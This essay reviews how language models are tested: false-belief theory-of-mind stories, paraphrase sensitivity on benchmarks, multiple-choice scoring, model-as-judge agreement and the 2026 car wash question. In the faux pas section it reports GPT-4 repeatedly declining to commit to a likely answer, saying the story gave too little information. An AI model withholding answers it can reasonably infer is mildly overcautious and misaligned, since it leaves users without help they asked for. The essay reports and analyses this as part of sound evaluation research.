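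Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief stories, in which a character believes something that the reader knows is untrue. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The reader is then asked what Sam thinks is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, but a reader who can't separate Sam's belief from the facts will answer popcorn.

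In another kind of story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes home, he should look for the cat in the basket.

### Kosinski's tests

Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave GPT models 40 such stories, 20 of each kind. Assistants who did not know his hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch, since the models had probably seen the classic ones in training. Each story also had a reversed version, for example with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. For each version, a model answered one question about the facts and two about the character, and it counted as solving the story only if all six answers were right.

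A version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70% of the stories. Its successor from that November, text-davinci-003, solved 93%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

However, a model could have passed the bag stories with a much simpler rule, answering every question about the bag with its contents and every question about Sam with the label. The rule still works when popcorn and chocolate are swapped, so new stories with the same structure can't exclude it.

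Kosinski made the test harder in a revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023). He gave each story three controls in which the character's belief should be true. In the controls for the bag story, Sam looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes it. Counting the reversed versions, a model now had to give 16 right answers to solve one story. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 stories, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies, while text-davinci-003 solved 20%. PNAS published the final version in 2024 with the same scores.

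For text-davinci-003, the revised paper gives a score of 90% on the original stories, 60% after corrections to them, and 20% after the controls were added. The last drop looks like proof that the model had used a shortcut, but the scoring could also have caused it. If a model gets one story and its reversed version right 60% of the time, and the three pairs of controls are equally hard, it will get all four pairs right only

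$$0.6^4 \approx 13\%$$

of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster in the same stories, so the expected drop would be smaller. Separate scores for the false-belief stories and the controls would show much more clearly whether the model was using a shortcut.

### Ullman's alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023) tested the shortcut by changing Kosinski's bag and cat stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. He then measured how likely GPT-3.5, the model that had scored 93%, was to give the old answer. He asked directly what the character believed, and also asked an indirect question, which was what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with the bag, in the first story and where the character will look for the cat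 in the second.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer, direct question | Wrong answer, indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
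| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The wrong answer was more likely in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the indirect question about the transparent bag, which an earlier version of Ullman's paper had also reported as a failure. He traced the difference to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which changed the most likely answer from "popcorn", at 58%, to "chocolate", at 53%.

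Ullman's cat stories also have a flaw that could confuse a careful reader. They include the original sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even in the version where Mark has phoned to tell him about the move.

Kosinski objected that Ullman had chosen two of the 40 stories and written eight alterations that the model failed. Ullman also said that he had not described every case he tried. If a model gets 90% of altered stories right, a tester who tries 20 alterations has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure, and one who tries 80 will find eight on average. Ullman's eight stories therefore don't show how often GPT-3.5 failed. They are still more informative than eight random errors, because each alteration removed a reason for the false belief and the model usually gave the original story's answer with high probability.

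Shapira and colleagues later applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories systematically. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% right when the container was transparent, while guessing between the two foods would give 50%. Ullman had found a real and common failure, although his examples could not show how common it was.

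### Should failures count for more than successes?

Ullman argued that a few failures on altered stories should outweigh many successes on standard ones. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely at 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99%, but the failure suggests that it has memorized answers instead of learning how to multiply.

Kosinski replied that failures need as much scrutiny as successes. He compared the stories a model fails to white swans and the stories it solves to black ones. Seeing a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones, or show how many swans are white. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Underprivileged children once failed an intelligence test question because they didn't know what a regatta was, and GPT-3.5 might similarly have failed because it didn't understand the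 word "transparent".

Ullman is right that the average can mislead. But his example justifies giving more weight to questions that distinguish the ability from a shortcut, whether the model gets them right or wrong. Memorizing small products would not help a machine calculate 213 × 261, so a correct answer should count heavily as evidence that it can multiply. GPT-4's correct answers on Kosinski's controls deserve extra weight for the same reason.

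Ullman chose not to provide a program for generating more alterations. He feared that developers would train models on its output, which would improve the models' scores without showing what they had learned. This is a real risk, but without a larger set of stories nobody can estimate a failure rate. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) recommends testing models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change after someone publishes a test.

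They also point out that some people use "theory of mind" to mean giving the answers that people give, while others mean reaching those answers by the same kind of process. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass a well-known test of whether animals recognize themselves in a mirror, but nobody would conclude that it recognized itself. Kosinski's scores are evidence about the answers, while Ullman's alterations were meant to test the process.

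### Finding the missing step

Pi and colleagues investigated why transparent containers caused so much trouble. They took 14 stories, added one piece of information at a time, and ran each version 20 times. GPT-4's scores were:

| Wording | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 20% |
| The container is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
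| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | 56% |

Explaining "transparent" made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion about vocabulary probably doesn't explain GPT-4's failures. Stating that the character recognized the contents produced the big improvement. Pi and colleagues then tested two other explanations for the improvement, because this wording had also moved the last mention of the label further from the answer and referred to the character's mind. The version about what the label says tested the distance, and the version about visualizing tested the reference to the mind. Both versions helped, but much less than the original wording had.

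The sentence that worked is a hint, because it supplies the step that the reader was supposed to infer. GPT-4's success with it therefore doesn't show that the model could solve the original story. Working out what someone knows from what they can see is arguably part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. But GPT-4 could use the information once the prompt supplied it, and the improvement appeared in 13 of the 14 stories. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the same hint, so it probably had other problems too.

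### What people do with the same stories

Ullman called his changes trivial because he assumed people would cope with them. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave this kind of altered story to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did badly, and Hu and colleagues note that language models did significantly worse than people. That gap is evidence that the models lack something people have, but a model's errors alone don't show this.

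The label may mislead people too. A final sentence about Sam reading the label suggests that the label matters, like an extra clause in a mathematics problem. Someone watching the scene would see the popcorn and might ignore the label.

A fair comparison also requires giving models and people similar preparation. In Andrew Lampinen's study of nested sentences, described earlier, language models caught up with trained people after seeing a few examples. The examples were a hint, but withholding them from the models favored the people, who had been trained.

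*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) discusses how a test can hide an ability by also requiring other skills. An altered theory-of-mind story, for example, may be longer, include more characters or require some understanding of physics. Developmental psychologists have found signs of theory of mind in younger children by making tests simpler in these respects.

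Hu and colleagues therefore recommend listing a test's extra demands and adding control questions to check whether the model can meet them. In a story about a transparent box, one could ask what a passer-by would see inside. If the model can't answer that, its failure on the belief question is weak evidence that it lacks theory of mind. They make an exception for products that could harm people, where a model may need to succeed however complicated the situation is.

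### The faux pas test

Strachan and colleagues' main study shows how to reword a question after a model fails it without just trying wordings until one works. They gave five theory-of-mind tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test for comparison. GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except the one about faux pas, remarks that offend someone because the speaker doesn't know something.

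In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer was no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

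- GPT-4 could not infer what Lisa knew.
- It could think of the right explanation but not tell that it was the likeliest.
- It could identify the likeliest explanation but would not commit itself without proof.

To find out, they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. If GPT-4 couldn't make the inference, it should still fail. If it couldn't rank the two possibilities, it should treat them as equally plausible. GPT-4 got every story right, as the third explanation predicted. GPT-3.5 also improved, but failed to recognize the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

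This rewording fixed a flaw in the original question. The story never states what Lisa knew, so "unclear" was a defensible answer, and asking for the likelier explanation doesn't reveal which one it is. The same rewording was also applied to all 15 stories, not just the ones GPT-4 had failed.

But the correct answer was still always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. Llama 2 had done suspiciously well on the original test. Although it was the weakest model overall, it beat the human participants, scoring 100% in all but one chat.

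Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another that the speaker did, and in the third it gave no indication. They tested 900 more people, each on one item, and collected 90 answers from each model for each version.

GPT-4's answers changed in the right direction in both cases, as people's did. It was unsure in 42 of the 90 neutral cases, compared with 6 when the speaker seemed not to know and 17 when the speaker seemed to know. Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often when the speaker seemed not to know, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral stories and those where the speaker seemed to know. It also found an offensive remark in every story. In the neutral stories, people found one 19% of the time and GPT-4 15%. Llama 2's perfect score had come at least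 partly from a bias that happened to match the answer key.

The experiments give good evidence that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker probably knew, but they don't show why it didn't commit to an answer when asked the original question. Strachan and colleagues suspect the cause was OpenAI's efforts to stop its models making unsupported claims, but the question may have required more certainty than the story allowed.

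### Newer models

Models have since done well on harder tests of the standard kind. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, by Street, Siy and colleagues, tested models on nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another believes about a third person, and GPT-4 performed at the level of adults.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argued that success on isolated tasks is still not enough to show theory of mind, because developers may have trained their models on such tasks. They propose testing models on stories with transparent containers, where wrongly inferring a false belief would indicate this training. That is a doubtful sign, because people also make mistakes on similar stories. Their better proposal is to write stories that differ from the published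 ones in their whole pattern, not just in the names and objects.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote two new stories for each of seven of Ullman's eight alterations. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini with reasoning switched on. These models now handled the transparent bag well. On the ten stories about bags, labels and phone calls, they earned 91% of the available points on average, while Claude with reasoning switched off earned 70%.

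The four remaining stories put the object in a transparent container or on top of something. Of the four reasoning models' 16 answers to these stories, 14 earned no points and two earned half marks. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude's reasoning contained the phrase "classic false belief task" and the conclusion that Adu would look on the chest.

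De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require picturing the scene, but habit explains Claude's remark at least as well. The expected answer is also debatable, since Adu might head for the chest before he notices the flower, and the researchers did not test the stories on people. Their scoring was also somewhat lenient, because a model could earn half marks by correcting itself when asked "Why?", and that question can suggest that the first answer was wrong.

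The same paper also cites scores from earlier research, which show that a high score on false-belief stories can come from a bias. On a reworded set of stories like the one about John's cat, OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% right when the character's belief was false but only 36% when it was true. The older GPT-4o had the opposite problem, getting 38.5% right when the belief was false and 80.5% when it was true.

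Researchers have also automated the search for failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for difficult belief stories. On its stories, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance. A program can produce many more stories than Ullman did by hand, but the score still depends on how extensively the program searches, so it doesn't estimate how often these models would misjudge beliefs in ordinary stories.

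Studying a model's internals gives evidence that doesn't depend on choosing stories this way. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B solves false-belief stories and found components that track when a representation no longer matches the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared with out-of-date photographs, which involve no beliefs. This suggests that the model has a general way of detecting mismatches, though it may also have some mechanisms specific to beliefs. Detecting mismatches would help with the original popcorn story, but the model would need another mechanism to work out whether Sam can see through the bag.

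## The same benchmark under many wordings

A few altered stories can show that wording matters, but not how often. To measure that, researchers reword every question in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and count how many answers change. Rewording the questions a model got right as well as those it got wrong avoids the bias of looking for a better wording only after a failure.

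The best-known early result is from 2023, when Sclar and colleagues showed, according to Faghih and colleagues, that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could move a score by as much as 76 percentage points. That is the maximum, and the typical effect may be smaller. In 2024 Mizrahi and colleagues argued that results from a single prompt are unreliable. Both studies used models older than those that reason at length before answering, so they are better evidence about how to run a test than about current models.

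### Rewording four benchmarks

In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues reported how 13 models answered paraphrased questions from four benchmarks, using between 152 and 1,129 questions from each. SimpleQA asks for short facts, and TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. Four of the models came from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. The other nine were publicly downloadable models from Meta and Alibaba with at most 32 billion parameters.

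GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request to the model included a cue about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or tone, such as sounding polite or casual. A program discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Each remaining paraphrase had to pass two checks: GPT-4.1-mini judged whether it asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two versions implied each other. Five people also examined about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs and 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs.

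The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. On the two factual benchmarks, four of the 13 models also graded the answers, marking each one as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four agreed. The grading instructions were the same for every paraphrase.

### Steady averages and changing answers

A model's average accuracy over all the wordings was usually within 5 points of its score on the original questions, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Verdicts on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues found that the verdict on the original question differed from the most common verdict across its wordings for up to 23% of questions. In up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, a model received at least two different verdicts.

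These maxima come from Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. On the factual benchmarks, they also include changes from "incorrect" to "not attempted". For the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the verdict changed on 22% of SimpleQA questions, but the model answered only about 1% of them correctly, so nearly all of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. For GPT-4.1, the verdict changed on 3% of GSM8K questions, 5% of MATH-500, 9% of TruthfulQA and 14% of SimpleQA.

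The averages stayed steady because gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1 answered about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and missed the other 642. When each question was scored by its most common verdict across the wordings, about 45 of the 398 were no longer correct, and about 46 of the 642 became correct. The score moved by only 0.1 points, although the verdict changed for about 91 questions.

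Someone comparing two models on a whole benchmark can therefore often rely on the original wording. A person who asks a single question has less reason to trust the answer, as the gap between best-case and all-wordings accuracy shows:

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average accuracy | Best-case accuracy | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
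| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B without reasoning, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

GPT-4o answered about 20% of the SimpleQA questions correctly as originally worded, but only about 8% correctly under every wording. The paper's mathematics figures for accuracy under every wording are less dependable, because it gives both 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K.

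### The effect of bad paraphrases

A single bad paraphrase can make a model fail the all-wordings test, so this measure depends heavily on the quality of the rewording. People disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. Suppose that 7.6% of the paraphrases really did change the question, and that these were spread at random. The average GSM8K question had 8.44 paraphrases, so the share of questions with at least one bad paraphrase would be about

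$$1 - 0.924^{8.44} \approx 49\%$$

A bad paraphrase doesn't always change the answer, so the effect on the scores would be smaller than this. But the GSM8K results suggest that some paraphrases were faulty, because average accuracy was 3 to 6 points below the original score for all 13 models, strong and weak alike. The models might also have memorized the original wording, since GSM8K has been public since 2021. However, a model relying on memory should have gotten most paraphrases of an affected question wrong, and scores based on each question's most common verdict usually moved by less than 2 points.

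Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter that also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. The share of questions with a changed verdict barely changed for Llama 3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%, but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. They concluded that their findings did not depend on the filter. This is right for the weaker models, but about a third of GPT-4.1's apparent instability and about half of GPT-4.1-mini's disappeared. Mistakes in the test may therefore account for a larger share of apparent failures in better models.

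### Model size and reasoning

The six Qwen3 models differ mainly in size, and each can run with or without extended reasoning. Without reasoning, rewording changed the verdict on 22% of TruthfulQA questions for the smallest model and 14% for the largest. With reasoning, the largest model's figure fell to 9.5% on TruthfulQA and from 6.2% to 2.1% on MATH-500.

Averaged over the four benchmarks, reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency, but SimpleQA was an exception for most model sizes. Reasoning raised the largest model's share of changed verdicts on SimpleQA from 15.0% to 20.5%, while its accuracy fell from 4.2% to 3.8%. This may be because writing out steps helps a model work out an answer but can't supply a fact it never learned. The comparison is rough because the results with reasoning cover fewer questions, for example 840 instead of 1,024 on SimpleQA.

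None of the 13 models was among the strongest available in 2026. Since larger models and reasoning models were generally more consistent, these percentages probably overstate how often the best current models change their answers to questions of the same difficulty.

### Does one right answer show hidden knowledge?

Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a measure of "latent capability". They argue that a model writing its own answer is very unlikely to be right by chance. For example, a model guessing the capital of France from all cities would have thousands of candidates. They conclude that a model that answers correctly under even one wording must have the information and sometimes fail to retrieve it. Gwern Branwen made much the same argument about GPT-3 in 2020.

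The argument works when a model knows nothing about the answer, but often it knows something. Suppose a question asks for the year of an event, and the model has learned only the decade. If it picks a year from that decade at random, it has a 10% chance of being right under each wording. With nine wordings, the chance of at least one right answer is

$$1 - 0.9^9 \approx 61\%$$

Best-case accuracy would then count the model as knowing the year for about six in ten such questions. Turning off random sampling doesn't prevent this, because each new wording changes the probabilities and can change which of two almost equally likely years the model gives. The measure also doesn't correct for the number of wordings, which varies between questions because the filters discarded more paraphrases of some than of others.

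Of the 642 SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 missed in their original wording, it answered about 131 correctly under at least one paraphrase, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. But "correct" was the most common verdict for only about 46 of them. The original wording of these 46 probably hid something that GPT-4.1 knew. The other 85 are weaker evidence, since partial knowledge combined with luck could produce the same result.

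A better check would be to run the original wording nine times with random sampling. If the best of nine runs did as well as the best of nine wordings, the rewording would have added nothing beyond extra attempts. Faghih and colleagues describe repeated sampling as complementary to their method and did not make this comparison.

For the mathematics problems, they recorded the number each model gave as well as whether it was right. When the smallest Qwen3 model was given two randomly chosen wordings of the same GSM8K problem, it got one right and the other wrong 23% of the time, but gave different numbers 42% of the time. It therefore often gave two different wrong answers, which looks more like careless calculation than a fixed misunderstanding of the problem. The figures for GPT-4.1 were only 8% and 10%.

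### Letting the model paraphrase first

If a model has knowledge that some wordings fail to bring out, it might do better by paraphrasing the question before answering. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA by having seven models write several paraphrases of each question and then give one final answer. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, which they took as a sign that the method recovers hidden knowledge.

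The number of wrong answers suggests a different explanation for some of the models. In this table, an attempt is any answer graded correct or incorrect:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
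| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |

GPT-3.5's correct answers rose by 3 points and its wrong answers by almost 29. It had mostly stopped declining to answer, even though the new prompt told it to say when it didn't know. Guessing on more questions can produce a few more correct answers. GPT-4o attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of those right. Only GPT-4.1 improved without a noticeable rise in errors, and its gain was small.

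These gains are much smaller than those Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with a similar method. Many of their tasks were ambiguous or required several steps, unlike most short factual questions.

### Sensitivity in the scoring

A model's score also depends on how a program marks its output right or wrong. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, argue that some of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording comes from this step. They cite a 2025 study by Molfese and colleagues in which different ways of scoring the same multiple-choice benchmark produced scores more than ten points apart.

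Janeiro and colleagues examined a common method of scoring multiple-choice questions without having the model write an answer. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. Because the probability depends on the exact wording, a correct option in unusual words can get a lower probability than a wrong one in familiar words.

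On a question about identifying a mineral, a small model gave the right option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", a log probability of −28.9. Values closer to zero mean more probable text. "Weigh the mineral" scored −11.6, so the program marked the model wrong. When the researchers reworded the right option as "Streak test", it scored −10.6, the highest of the options.

Their method, ParaEval, gives every option up to five extra wordings and uses the most probable one. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is wording *j* of option *i* and *q* is the question, the option's score is

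$$s_i = \max_j \log P\left(a_i^{(j)} \mid q\right)$$

A test of ParaEval used two small models trained from scratch, one on English text and the other on the same text machine-translated into Spanish and back, so that both were trained on the same facts in different words. Under standard scoring, the first model led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most likely continuation of a text. With ParaEval, the difference on ARC-Easy was 0.1 points, and the second model led by 1.3 points on HellaSwag.

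This is good evidence that wording caused much of the original difference, but it depends on the assumption that both models learned equally well. A cruder measure would also make two models look more alike. A separate experiment with English and Spanish models supports the researchers' view. The English model led by 5.3 points on ARC-Easy under standard scoring, but when both models had to write their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

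### Rewording only the right answer

Janeiro and colleagues also tested what happens when only the correct option gets extra wordings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects, the results were:

| Model | Original options | Only the right option reworded | All options reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their English model, 1 billion parameters | 33.3% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
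| Their English model, 8 billion parameters | 41.2% | 69.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.1% | 66.0% | 54.1% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 58.4% | 66.9% | 59.7% |

Rewording the right option nearly doubled the smallest model's score. Janeiro and colleagues take similar gains on other benchmarks as confirmation that the model has the knowledge and that many errors come from mismatched wording. But the right option had up to six chances to look probable, while each wrong option had only one. When every option got the same number of chances, almost all of the gain disappeared. A tester who rewords a question only after a wrong answer gives the model the same kind of one-sided help.

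Individual answers still changed in both directions. For the smallest English model on ARC-Easy, 102 wrong answers became right under ParaEval and 149 right answers became wrong. In one of the new failures, the model had originally given the correct option, "They slow down", a much higher probability than "They speed up". When the options were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", it gave them almost equal probabilities, with the wrong one slightly ahead. The earlier success had depended on the wording, so it was poor evidence that the model had the relevant knowledge.

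ParaEval and best-case accuracy both take the best result over several wordings. But ParaEval does this for the wrong options too, which largely cancels the benefit of extra attempts, while best-case accuracy has no such correction.

The study's larger models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, generally did better in English than in Spanish, and ParaEval reduced these gaps without closing them. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the gap for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 4.4 to 3.1 points. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in ability, since developers usually train such models on far more English than Spanish. Janeiro and colleagues also cite Brittlebench, a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues. It found that changing a prompt without changing its meaning lowered the performance of frontier models by up to 12% and reversed most comparisons between models. The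 strongest models of early 2026 were therefore still sensitive to such changes, although we can again infer little about the usual effect from a maximum.

### Reading probabilities or asking questions

Hu and Levy seem to reach the opposite conclusion about probabilities. In their 2023 experiments, described earlier, reading probabilities directly generally worked better than asking questions. Older models' answers had a correlation of up to 0.79 with the direct readings when the question was which word was likely to come next, but only 0.2 when it was whether a sentence was good English. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge of language.

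The two findings are compatible because the tests used different kinds of options. To test grammar, Hu and Levy compared pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". The sentences are almost identical, so the difference in probability comes mostly from the grammar. The options in a science test can differ in length, style and familiarity as well as in truth, and all of these affect the probability. Direct readings are therefore most useful when the options differ only in the feature the tester wants to measure.

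This also complicates Hu and Levy's suggestion that a model's probabilities for sentences could count as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. That makes sense for grammar, where sentence probabilities are what one wants to know. For facts, the mineral question shows that a model can give a true statement a low probability because of the statement's style, so the probabilities don't directly measure what the model knows either.

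The models in Faghih and colleagues' study wrote their own answers, so the way a program scores multiple-choice options can't explain the results. Grading mistakes could explain some of the changes. The graders were also language models, and their verdicts may depend on wording too.

### Models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether paraphrasing the grading instructions changes the grades. They took instructions from published studies, had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each, and gave all five versions to five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, at a temperature of almost zero.

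They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When a model graded the same answers five times with identical instructions, kappa was 0.89. With paraphrased instructions, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, but the values in its table of results by task average 0.40. Ten people who graded answers using the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

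Some of the paraphrases were not quite equivalent. One version asked whether a response was understandable, and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard, so a judge could correctly answer them differently. People who compared the instructions rated them 76 out of 100 on average for requiring the same task. But the human graders received the same instructions and agreed much more, so the differences in meaning probably don't account for the whole drop.

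Agreement was highest when the task had a clear standard. Kappa averaged 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from a given text, but only 0.28 for rating open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

As with the paraphrased benchmarks, the overall results varied less than the individual verdicts. On the three data sets with public human ratings, the grades' correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 higher under the best of the five instructions than under the original. Averaging the grades from all five versions raised the correlation more, from 0.42 to 0.54 on one data set and from 0.49 to 0.54 on another. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with grading several times using the same instructions, so the improvement may come partly from repetition.

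Different instructions could also change which model ranked first. In a test of factual answers, the ranking of four models changed in 43% of comparisons between instructions, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. In one test of dialogue, the ranking never changed. With only 100 answers per task, models of similar quality can easily swap places, so the changes in rank may reflect close scores as much as an unreliable judge.

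To support their claim that the problem persists in newer models, Subasic and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other. This doesn't test the claim, which depends on how often GPT-5.1 agrees with itself after a change of wording.

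## The car wash question of 2026

On February 15, 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted a question he had put to four chatbots. It began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, as the independent researcher Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

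People disagreed about whether the joke was a good test. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one user who considered it better than the Turing test and another who called it a "stupid and unclear example." Within a few weeks, others had turned the question into experiments.

### One run and ten runs

Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers, published the first large test on February 19. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes the set-up. Each model received the original question with no other instructions, had to choose "drive" or "walk", and had to give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then ran the question ten more times on every model:

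| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

Altogether, the models chose "drive" in 106 of 530 runs, or 20%, close to the 21% from the earlier single run of each model. One run per model was therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, but it was misleading about particular models. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on the single run and then wrongly on all ten later runs. GLM-4.7 answered wrongly at first and then correctly in 6 of 10 runs.

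Wunderlich took those six successes as a sign that GLM-4.7 clearly has the capability. But with only two options, guessing at random would do at least as well 38% of the time, so the count alone shows little. A good reason for the answer is better evidence. The smaller GLM-4.7 Flash was right in only four runs, but in one of them it explained that walking would mean pushing or carrying the car.

Some models gave the right answer for bad reasons that had nothing to do with where the car was. On the single run, Sonar and Sonar Pro cited studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency and argued that driving 50 meters pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Sonar repeated this argument in all ten later runs but wrongly concluded each time that one should walk.

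Some wrong answers, however, contained the right fact. In Opper's published raw data, Claude Opus 4.1 chose "walk" every time, yet in several runs it added that the car would have to go to the car wash anyway, and justified walking by supposing a first trip on foot to pay or look around. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, then chose "walk". Scoring only the chosen word misses both kinds of case.

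### Ten thousand people

To find out whether people would do better, Opper had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich wrote that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored at least 8 out of 10, so people beat 46.

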